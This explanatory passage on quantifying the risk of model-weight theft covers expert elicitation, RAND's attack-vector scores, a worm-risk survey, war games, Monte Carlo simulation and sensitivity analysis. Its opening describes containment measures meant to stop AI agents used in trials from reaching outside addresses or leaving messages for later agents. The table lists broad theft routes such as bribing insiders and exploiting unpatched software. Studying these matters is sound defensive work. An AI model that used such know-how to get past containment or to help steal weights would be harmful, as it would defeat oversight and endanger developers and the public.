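The example developer adds three precautions because its testers use AI agents in some of the trials. Before each trial, an engineer who did not build the replica tries to reach an outside address from it. A separate system monitors outgoing traffic and automatically cuts the connection if it detects any. The developer also wipes the replica after every trial and gives the agents no shared storage. This keeps one agent from leaving tools or messages for the next and makes the trials more nearly independent.

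## Obtaining probabilities from experts and from play

In the live trials, testers who already had a working login reached the weight store in four of 20 attempts, which gave the example developer a figure for one step of a theft. The developer had supplied the logins, so the trials could not measure how often an outsider would obtain one. Each trial also ended when the tester opened a marked file, before anyone tried to move two terabytes out of the company. For these two steps, the developer relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them.

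### Turning a vague worry into a question

The managers' first draft of the question for the experts is "How likely is a break-in?" One expert might count any case of an employee typing a password into a fake login page as a break-in, and answer 95%. Another might count only cases where intruders take control of the servers, and answer 5%. Both could be right, because they are estimating the probabilities of different events, but the average of their answers would not be the probability of either event.

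The developer's question about the theft as a whole already named an attacker, a period and a loss. A question about a single step needs the same precision, and must also fix the defence:

> Suppose that in 2027 ten professional criminals, with $1 million and no accomplice inside the company, set out to steal our model weights, and that our defences are the same as they are today. What is the probability that they obtain a working login to our office network within four months?

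A question is clear enough if someone who could read every log and the criminals' own messages could later answer it yes or no without asking what it meant. The outcome it asks about also has to match the start of the next step. The live trials began with a working login, so a question about stolen passwords would leave a gap, because a password alone may not get past a second check such as a physical security key.

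The question assumes that the criminals attack. How many groups will try in a year is a separate matter. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also separates how often an attack begins from the probability that it succeeds and the harm it does. An expert who confuses the frequency of attacks with their chance of success might give a low probability because few criminals have heard of the company. If the analysts then multiply that probability by a low number of attacks, they count the company's obscurity twice.

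For the last step, the developer asks how likely the same group is to get a complete copy out before anyone stops the transfer, given that it has opened the weight file.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

Putting the experts in a room and asking for a number would be quicker, but Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, list several habits that make such numbers unreliable. People overestimate the probability of likely events and underestimate that of unlikely ones. They anchor on the first figure they hear. They also neglect base rates. For example, an analyst might judge an alert by how suspicious it looks and forget that nearly all such alerts are false.

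RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the useful part of a discussion without the social pressure. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates the answers without names, the experts revise theirs, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Nicholson and colleagues built a Delphi-style process into software that helps groups construct causal models. Users must commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, so the group starts with as many different ideas as possible. Anonymity and a moderator then help stop the group from following its most opinionated members instead of its most knowledgeable ones.

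*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, and many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some structure helps, but weaker evidence for choosing Delphi over other structured procedures.

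The IDEA protocol is named after its stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and answer privately. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them openly, mainly to share evidence and check whether they interpret the question the same way. Each gives a second private answer, and the facilitator averages these without requiring the experts to agree. To counter overconfidence, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then their best guess. For quantities, they also state how sure they are that their range contains the true value.

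In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Victoria Hemming and colleagues report a test of IDEA in which 76 participants in eight groups predicted future events at the Great Barrier Reef. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers could score every answer. Pooled answers almost always scored better than individual ones, and the second round improved both. Nobody can score most estimates of weight theft this way, so the result only indirectly supports using the protocol to estimate what criminals will do.

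Both procedures usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which the analyst knows the answers. A security panel might be asked how many of a named firm's staff clicked on a fake message in last year's drill. For each question, experts state a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Out of 20 answers, about two should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. An expert who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss eight or more only about 0.04% of the time. Cooke's score also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the answer by making the range wide enough. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

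In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this weighting with equal weights across 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and narrowness, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. The gain came from narrower ranges, which help a decision-maker only if the true values still fall inside them as often as stated. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one, and these are hard to find in a field where victims hide their losses.

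### RAND's scores for weight theft

A developer without time for these methods might borrow figures from RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them how feasible each of 38 attack vectors was for each level of attacker, invited them to correct the provisional scores, and then held workshops where they could debate in person.

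The process had rounds, like Delphi, but it gave experts a provisional figure to anchor on. The researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so any one score may reflect far fewer than 32 opinions. Some experts offered comments or ranges instead of scores, so RAND describes the published figures as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

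RAND attached a probability to each score. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the results:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
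| Expanding access from a first foothold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reconstructing weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table is a useful guide to which attacks become realistic at which grade. For example, the score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. But the scores don't measure the risk to the example developer or to any other particular company.

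RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus any specific defence the attack targets. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The example developer's own result shows how much these assumptions matter. An OC3 attacker scores 5, meaning a chance of more than 80%, for expanding access from a foothold, yet the developer's testers got from a login to the weight store in 20% of trials. The two figures are compatible because the testers faced stronger defences, had 40 hours rather than the months a criminal group has, and had to reach the store itself.

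RAND also leaves unclear whose chances the scores describe. A note under its table refers to an arbitrary actor from each grade, but under the accompanying instructions the scores represent the actor most capable of the attack. The difference is large in OC3, which contains both hacking gangs and disgruntled employees. A gang may struggle with bribery and an employee with exploiting software flaws, yet the table shows a 4 for both attacks. The product of two such scores could describe an attacker who combines the best abilities of several real ones.

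The scale is coarsest at low probabilities, where a risk analyst most needs detail. A score of 1 covers both a 0.1% chance and a 19% chance. Taken literally, it would allow for an amateur staging a military takeover on one attempt in six. For a loss as serious as stolen weights, the difference between 0.1% and 19% could decide whether a company builds a new facility.

### The 2026 scores for stolen know-how

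Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for research know-how with 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The experts filled in worksheets beforehand, and the researchers interviewed eight people at greater length.

According to the study's methods chapter, experts gave each attack a yes-or-no rating, and the researchers pooled these and converted them to a five-point scale. A later chapter describes the ratings as running from 1 to 5. The difference affects what the scores mean. Under the first account, if the score follows the share of experts who answer yes, and experts answer yes when they think an attack is more likely than not to work, then an attack gets the top score when all 20 put its chance at 55% and the bottom score when all 20 put it at 45%. The score would then measure agreement among the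 experts more than probability.

The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing knowledge into compartments. Readers can therefore use the broad findings but cannot check a particular score. The experts consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious threat, perhaps partly because three of the 20 specialized in human intelligence attacks and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise.

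### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts gave similar answers about conventional hacking, such as the use of stolen credentials and misconfigured systems, but their answers varied widely on spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. They differed most over attacks that use signals leaking from equipment and over attackers who know of many software flaws that the maker doesn't. Few security professionals see these attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

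Averaging estimates is harder to defend when only one expert in ten has seen a relevant classified case. That expert's estimate may be more informative than the other nine together, but an expert who cannot describe the case will not be able to persuade the others. A facilitator can at least ask everyone to record whether their estimate depends on direct experience, and keep the outlying estimate visible.

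Most of the experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible it was to attack AI systems themselves, for example by reconstructing a model's weights from its answers. A middling score for such an attack could mean shared ignorance or a well-supported estimate near 50%. Collecting ranges as well as best guesses would help distinguish the two.

Other disputes were about trade-offs rather than probabilities. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about measures that slow research down, supporters and critics generally did not deny the slowdown or the security need, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. More evidence about attackers would not settle that disagreement, and averaging the answers would hide a choice that the company's managers have to make.

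### Conditional questions and the worm survey

Some probabilities depend on an event that has not happened yet, such as the release of a more capable AI model. In a conditional question, experts assume that the event has happened and estimate the probability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) used such questions in a pilot survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute.

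A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti study worms that destroy or encrypt data and estimate that the two major cases of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is the "elite exploit", an attack that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, takes extensive control of each machine and works against widely used software.

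Respondents had to assume that, by the end of 2025, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Thirteen superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave, in July and August 2025.

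| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, given the new capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over a world with no further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, given the new capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

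The groups disagreed about the size of the risk but agreed that the capability would roughly triple the chance of a very damaging worm. People often find it easier to judge how much a risk would change than how large it is, so this ratio may be more dependable than the estimates of the risk's size. But it is not wholly independent of the researchers' views, because respondents had read a 16-page briefing that the researchers wrote. The briefing left out the researchers' probability estimates to avoid anchoring respondents.

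The 41% is not a forecast that a $10 billion worm was 41% likely in 2026. To get an overall probability, an analyst also needs the chance that the condition holds. The median expert's figures imply a chance of about 12% without the capability. If an analyst gave the capability an invented 20% chance of arriving in time, the overall figure would be

0.20 × 41% + 0.80 × 12% ≈ 18%

Even this is rough, because the 12% assumes no further AI progress, and AI could improve without reaching the threshold.

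The damage estimates show how an elicitation can go wrong in the tail. Respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied and added them to get an expected figure. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Taking the very bottom of that range, this one answer contributes

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

That is about as much as the yearly average from all major data-damaging worms between 2009 and 2025. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance by intuition, yet the expected damage depends heavily on which they write down. Halstead and Righetti found the baseline damage estimates implausibly high and trusted their other methods more.

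They also had trouble with wording, even after testing drafts of the questions twice. The first wave asked about attackers' abilities and willingness over three months, although the goal was to estimate yearly risk, so a second wave extended the period to 12 months. Only four experts answered that wave, along with 13 superforecasters. Another question asked whether at least one attacker in each grade would be willing to release a worm. The answer depends on how many attackers the respondent thinks there are. The researchers later wished they had asked for that number separately.

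With so few experts, one changed answer could noticeably move a median. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents never discussed their answers, so the survey lacked the exchange of reasons that Delphi and IDEA depend on. Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition is met. This condition may be met sooner than most respondents thought. The median expert expected that to happen in the early 2030s, but after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Halstead and Righetti found it difficult to rule out that an unrestricted model of that standard would meet the condition.

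Conditional questions are most useful when a decision-maker controls the condition. The survey also asked what would happen if the developer kept the model private with safeguards, or gave trusted defenders four months with it before a public release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. Similarly, the example developer could ask its own panel to estimate the chance of theft with and without a night shift.

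### What a war game can add to an estimate

Suppose the example developer plays its theft scenario three times and the red team steals the weights twice. The exact 95% confidence interval for the red team's success rate runs from 9% to 99%, so entering 67% in the risk assessment would be a mistake.

Playing more games would narrow the interval, to about 61% to 72% with 200 wins in 300 games. But it would still estimate only how often these players win this scenario in front of these umpires, and the organisers chose the players, the scenario and the umpires.

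The game's result is partly expert opinion. For example, three assessors' estimates and a die roll determined whether a second alert sounded in the developer's fourth turn. An analyst who combined the game's result with expert estimates would count the assessors' opinions twice.

A game is better at correcting experts' understanding of how an attack could happen. An expert working from a network diagram would probably have missed the second copy of the weights and the unanswered telephone, both of which were found in the developer's game. Finding a missing attack route can change an estimate far more than carefully averaging the experts' answers, because every expert may have missed the same route.

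In *A Wargame-Augmented Knowledge Elicitation Method for the Agile Development of Novel Systems*, Dorton, Maryeski and colleagues (2020) used a game to draw out what future operators would need to know when working with a system that did not exist yet. Participants strongly agreed that the game helped them uncover and discuss assumptions, and rated it good for judging whether a concept would work. These ratings reflect participants' opinions of the game and don't show whether their judgements were right. The researchers saw some people leave the work to others, a common problem as teams approach ten members. They also warned that junior military staff are less likely to contradict their seniors, so they asked the most junior person to begin the analysis. They planned to look for ways to collect individual votes, and asking each participant for a private estimate before and after play would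 provide them.

There is some direct evidence that play can improve accuracy, at least for predicting people's decisions. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave descriptions of six real conflicts to people who did not know the outcomes. People using their own judgement predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested on nine conflicts whether imagining the other side's position was enough. Students who did so were right 33% of the time and more experienced forecasters 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who played the roles against one another were right 60% of the time.

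These differences are large, although they come from a small number of conflicts. They suggest that interaction between players reveals something that thinking hard about a conflict does not. But the participants were choosing among a few possible decisions. A game might therefore help the developer predict whether its night analyst will cut off an account, but there is much less reason to expect a game to improve an estimate of how often software detects a large transfer.

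The developer uses the game to challenge its experts' estimates. The experts answer the question about copying the weights, read the game's log, and answer again, giving a reason for any change. One expert, who had assumed that staff would suspend a suspicious account within minutes, raises the estimate after reading that the blue team decided to wait until 8:00. The revision is sensible, although it relies on one team's decision on one night. Another expert raises an estimate because the thieves had copied 384 gigabytes by morning, but withdraws the change when the facilitator points out that this amount depended partly on the die. The facilitator also asks whether a revision relies on a fault that the developer has since repaired, such as the contractors' access to the second copy.

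### Combining the example developer's estimates

Three outside specialists estimate the first step, in which the criminals obtain a working login. Their first private answers are 5%, 30% and 60%. In the discussion, the specialist who answered 5% explains that all the company's employees use physical security keys, which make a stolen password useless on its own. The one who answered 60% has noticed that some suppliers' accounts still accept a code sent by text message. Each had overlooked the other's fact. Their second private answers are 15%, 30% and 45%.

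The plain average is

(15% + 30% + 45%) ÷ 3 = 30%

Another common method averages the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 15% becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the results and converts back:

| Estimate | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.176 | −1.735 |
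| 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| 45% | 0.818 | −0.201 |
| Average | | −0.928 |

An average of −0.928 corresponds to odds of about 0.395, and 0.395 ÷ 1.395 is about 28%.

The two methods nearly agree here because no estimate is extreme. If the first expert had answered 0.1%, the plain average would be 25% but the log-odds average would be only about 7%. Averaging log odds gives a very confident expert much more influence, which helps if the expert knows something but does harm if they are overconfident. An answer of exactly 0% would override all the other answers.

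Weighting the experts unequally could change the result more than the choice of average. If the three experts had earned weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on test questions, in the order of their estimates, the combined figure would be 25.5%. But the developer has too few suitable test questions to separate skill from luck, so it weights the experts equally.

The developer uses 30% for the first step and keeps a record of the three separate answers. The gap between 28% and 30% is trivial compared with that between 15% and 45%, which the developer can narrow by finding out how many suppliers' accounts still accept text messages.

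The last step is copying the weights out before anyone stops the transfer. The experts' second answers for this step average 25%, and the developer uses that figure, which applies only to a group that has already opened the weight file. The experts disagree mainly about whether anyone would notice 23 days of steady traffic from the main store and whether the thieves could find a faster way out.

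## Calculating the risk and its uncertainty

The example developer now has a probability for each step of a theft by an OC3 group of outsiders: 30% for obtaining a working login, 20% for getting from there to the weight store, and 25% for copying the weights out before anyone stops the transfer. Its experts expect about four such groups to try each year.

The developer has to build its estimate from these pieces because it has no thefts to count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Suppose ten similar companies had each gone three years without a theft, and would have noticed one. Those 30 company-years would still be consistent with a rate as high as 10% a year, by the approximation used for the live tests (three divided by the number of trials).

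### The basic model

The expected number of thefts is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of each step, given that the steps before it have succeeded:

4 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.06 thefts a year

This is an average of one theft every 17 years or so. If thefts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−0.06) ≈ 5.8%

where e is about 2.718. The expected number and the chance are nearly equal when both are small, but they soon separate. With 40 attempts a year, the developer would expect 0.6 thefts, and the chance of at least one would be 45%.

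The type of loss determines whether to multiply the damage by the expected number of successful attacks or by the chance of at least one. A company pays again for each successful ransom attack, so it needs the expected number. Most of the harm from stolen model weights comes from the first theft, so the developer needs the chance of at least one. If a theft would cost a hypothetical $100 million, the average yearly loss is about $5.8 million.

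Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a general version of this model. If *N* attackers each face *n* layers of defence, and an attacker beats any one layer with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If an attacker beats each layer one time in four, adding two layers cuts the success rate to a sixteenth of what it was, which more than offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. This is encouraging for defenders who expect AI to multiply the number of attacks. But if each new layer shares weaknesses with the old ones and stops only half of the attackers who reach it, the defender needs four extra layers instead of two.

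### When the steps depend on one another

The developer's outsider scenario excludes attacks with inside help. Suppose the developer had included them instead, so that its three figures were averages over all attempts, and one in five attempts had a secret helper on the staff.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Obtain login | Reach store | Copy weights out | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
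| With inside help | 20% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| Without inside help | 80% | 15% | 10% | 18.75% | 0.28% |
| Average over all attempts | | 30% | 20% | 25% | 5.6% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but an attempt now succeeds 5.6% of the time instead of 1.5%. The developer should therefore expect 0.225 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one in a year rises from 5.8% to 20%. Attempts with inside help make up a fifth of the total but cause 96% of the thefts.

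The multiplication rule still works, but the averages are the wrong numbers to put into it. Of the groups that obtain a login, 60% have inside help, because helpers make that step much easier. The chance that a group with a login reaches the store is therefore

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 10% = 40%

A group that reaches the store has a 90% chance of having inside help and about a 47% chance of copying the weights out. Multiplying 30%, 40% and 47% gives the correct 5.6%. An analyst who tests each step separately, with testers who have no inside help, will not find the 40% or the 47%.

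The simplest remedy is to put attacks with inside help in their own scenario, as the developer did earlier. Where several causes interact, analysts can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events whose probability it changes. Here, "inside help" would have an arrow to each of the three steps. If analysts know that two quantities tend to rise and fall together but don't know why, they can use a copula, a function that links the quantities without changing the distribution of either. With both tools, analysts have to estimate extra numbers, such as the share of attempts with inside help.

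Inside help is only one possible common cause. A highly skilled group is better at every step, and one stolen login may open several systems. Dependence can also lower the risk. If a clumsy entry puts the security team on alert, the later steps become harder than they would be in separate tests.

Attackers can also resemble one another, which Lohn considers good news for defenders because a defence that stops one will probably stop the rest. In the extreme case, all four of the year's attempts succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one theft falls from 20% to 5.6%, the same as for a single attempt. Even then, the risk only returns to about what the developer estimated before allowing for inside help. The expected number of thefts stays at 0.225, because if one group succeeds, all four do.

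### Monte Carlo simulation

So far each input has been a single number, but the developer doesn't know any of them exactly. Suppose each of the four could be wrong by a factor of three either way. For attempts, this means the developer is 90% sure that the true figure is between about 1.3 and 12 a year.

Monte Carlo simulation shows how this uncertainty affects the result. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, with more likely values drawn more often. It multiplies the four values, records the answer, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The analyst then sorts the answers from lowest to highest. With 10,000 answers, the 500th and the 9,500th are the ends of a 90% range.

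In this case the analyst can work out an approximate answer by hand. Assume that each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so that an error of three times too high is as likely as one of three times too low. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and the spreads of independent quantities combine as squares:

√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 × ln 3 = ln 9

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of nine in either direction. It ranges from about 0.007 (0.06 ÷ 9) to 0.54 (0.06 × 9) thefts a year, which gives a 0.7% to 42% chance of at least one theft in a year.

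The best guess of 0.06 is now the median of the simulated answers. The average is much higher, about 0.15, because a best guess that is nine times too low is off by far more thefts than one that is nine times too high. Averaged over the whole distribution, the chance of at least one theft is about 11%, nearly twice the 5.8% that the best guesses gave, so a developer that multiplied its best guesses and ignored their uncertainty would underestimate the risk.

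The lognormal distribution is only an approximation here, because about 4% of the draws for the first step would put its probability above 100%. Analysts often use a beta distribution for probabilities because its values stay between 0% and 100%.

The factor of nine also depends on the errors being independent. If one expert who underestimates criminals supplied all four figures, all four could be too low by a factor of three, and the result would be too low by a factor of 81. This problem is separate from that of the inside helper, who made the steps of an attack depend on one another, and either can occur without the other.

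Some simulations draw random events instead of random inputs. In *HAVE* (2026), a paper on simulated copies of company networks, a simulated attacker moves through a map of the network, and each move succeeds or fails at random according to a probability on the map. The share of runs that reach the target, typically out of 10,000, is the estimated chance of a break-in. If the true chance were 1.5%, 10,000 runs would usually give an estimate between 1.3% and 1.7%. More runs would narrow that range but would not correct a wrong probability on the map.

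Analysts can combine the two kinds of simulation by drawing a possible theft rate in an outer loop and simulating many years at that rate in an inner loop. At a rate of 0.54, about 42% of the simulated years contain a theft, and at 0.007, fewer than 1% do. Keeping the results for each rate separate gives a family of risk curves, one per rate, which shows how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from not knowing the true rate. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for this level of detail when the stakes are high. It is the top level of a scale they take from Paté-Cornell, which starts with only naming a hazard.

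The damage from a successful attack can vary even more than the number of attacks. Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues simulated ransomware attacks on a machine learning system in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (2026) and estimated an average loss of about $1.6 million a year. The distribution of losses had a heavy tail, so very expensive outcomes were rare but more likely than under a bell curve.

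### Sensitivity analysis

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis varies one input across its range, holds the others at their best guesses, and measures how much the result changes. In the example, varying any one of the four inputs moves the result from 0.02 to 0.18 thefts a year, so no input matters more than the others. Learning the exact value of one input would narrow the final uncertainty only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6.7.

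The exercise is more useful when some inputs are more uncertain than others, as is probably the case in practice. The developer can test the middle step, but it has little evidence about how many criminal groups are interested in attacking it. Suppose the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 10 and each of the three steps by a factor of 2. The result is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would reduce that factor to 3.3, while knowing any one step exactly would barely reduce it. In that case, the developer would learn more from paying for intelligence about criminals than from running another series of live tests.

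It helps to examine what the probabilities of the important steps depend on, which varying those probabilities doesn't reveal. The developer's 25% for the last step assumes that copying takes 23 days at one megabyte per second. If the defenders have the same chance of noticing each day, that chance must be about 6%, because 0.94²³ is roughly 0.25. If the thieves found a route 20 times as fast, like the one in the war game, they would finish in 28 hours, with a 93% chance of going unnoticed. The expected number of thefts would rise from 0.06 to 0.22 a year, so the experts were right to argue about whether a faster route exists.

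Lohn treats defences of this kind separately, because they work by delaying an attacker long enough for someone to notice. His rule of thumb is to divide the time it takes to find and expel an intruder by the time the intruder takes to break one layer, and to have more layers than the result. If finding and expelling an intruder takes five days and breaking a layer takes two, three layers are enough. An AI agent that breaks a layer in half a day would raise the number to 11.

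The choice of formula can affect a risk estimate as much as any input. *HAVE* starts from CVSS scores, which rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It divides each score by ten and raises the result to a power to get the chance that an attacker succeeds. The researchers normally use a power of 1, but they also tried values from 0.5 to 2. For a flaw with a score of 5, raising the power from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance from 71% to 25%. If an attacker must exploit three such flaws in a row, the chance falls from 35% to 1.6%. Estimates based only on the scores varied substantially with the power used, but estimates made after the researchers' software had checked the machines themselves varied much less.

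A standard sensitivity analysis can't detect an error caused by leaving a factor out of the model. An analyst who varied the developer's four original inputs would not discover the effect of inside help, because the model has no input for it.

### A study of nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied these methods to nine kinds of cyberattack. The study concerns attacks made with AI, against targets such as businesses and infrastructure. It doesn't estimate the risk of attacks on AI developers, so the example developer can borrow its procedure but not its numbers. The procedure has six steps:

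1. Choose the scenarios. The nine range from phishing by an OC1 amateur to espionage by an OC5 state operation.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is a product of steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
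4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The researchers used two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step was the most laborious. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study that followed the IDEA protocol. The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks by OC3 criminals on small companies. Even so, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

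For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five written personas, each with its own background and habits of thought, and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers had tried this kind of human check on their estimates for a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is a good sign, but with only three trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 29%.

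#### What the models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI was already useful for writing personal messages and researching victims. AI good enough to solve all the tasks in both tests increased the damage further. The factor that most affected the results varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

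In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. But the researchers found that the arithmetic also contributed, because their estimates for a world without AI had long upper tails, which the simulated experts often replaced with narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

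The example developer's figures show how strong that effect can be. A best guess of 0.06 thefts with an uncertainty of a factor of nine gives an average of about 0.15. Reducing the uncertainty to a factor of three lowers the average to 0.075. The expected number of thefts halves even though the best guess stays the same, so the apparent reductions in the study are weak evidence that AI hindered anyone.

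The researchers also used a statistic called Borgonovo's delta to measure how far the distribution of total damage would shift if they knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single piece of research would resolve it, as in the developer's first example.

#### Human and simulated experts

The researchers could compare simulated and human experts only on ransomware attacks against small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower.

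Those gaps multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37, even if every probability were correct. In the study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Agreement on probabilities therefore gives little assurance about the total risk, particularly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree.

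The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because all five were the same AI model. The human estimates had heavier tails for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen what such systems could do. The simulated estimates followed no clear pattern. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

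The comparison shows only that the two groups differ, not that the humans were right, because there were no real attack data to score the answers against. One human expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should if they take the others' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

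Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models rely on simulated experts, treat defences as fixed, and don't link an attack's chance of success to the number of criminals who try it. The simulation also describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not the damage in a particularly bad year. The researchers expect this to underestimate the risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and would model those disasters separately.

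### One overall estimate or many small ones

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Fabien questioned whether so much multiplication was worthwhile. He guessed that experts would give better answers if the researchers described an AI system and asked for the likely yearly damage. An expert answering that question can consider anything that seems important, such as criminals crowding into a profitable kind of attack, while a fixed formula includes only the factors its designers chose.

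The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. If the question is broad, two experts may imagine quite different attacks, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the risk or about the question. Estimating each factor separately also shows where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know before reducing it. But the researchers conceded that multiplying the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

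Fabien was not persuaded by the argument about agreement. If experts agree on every small question but not on the total, he said, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the researchers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. The example of the inside helper supports his point. Two analysts could accept the same 30%, 20% and 25% and still reasonably disagree about whether the yearly chance of theft is 6% or 20%.

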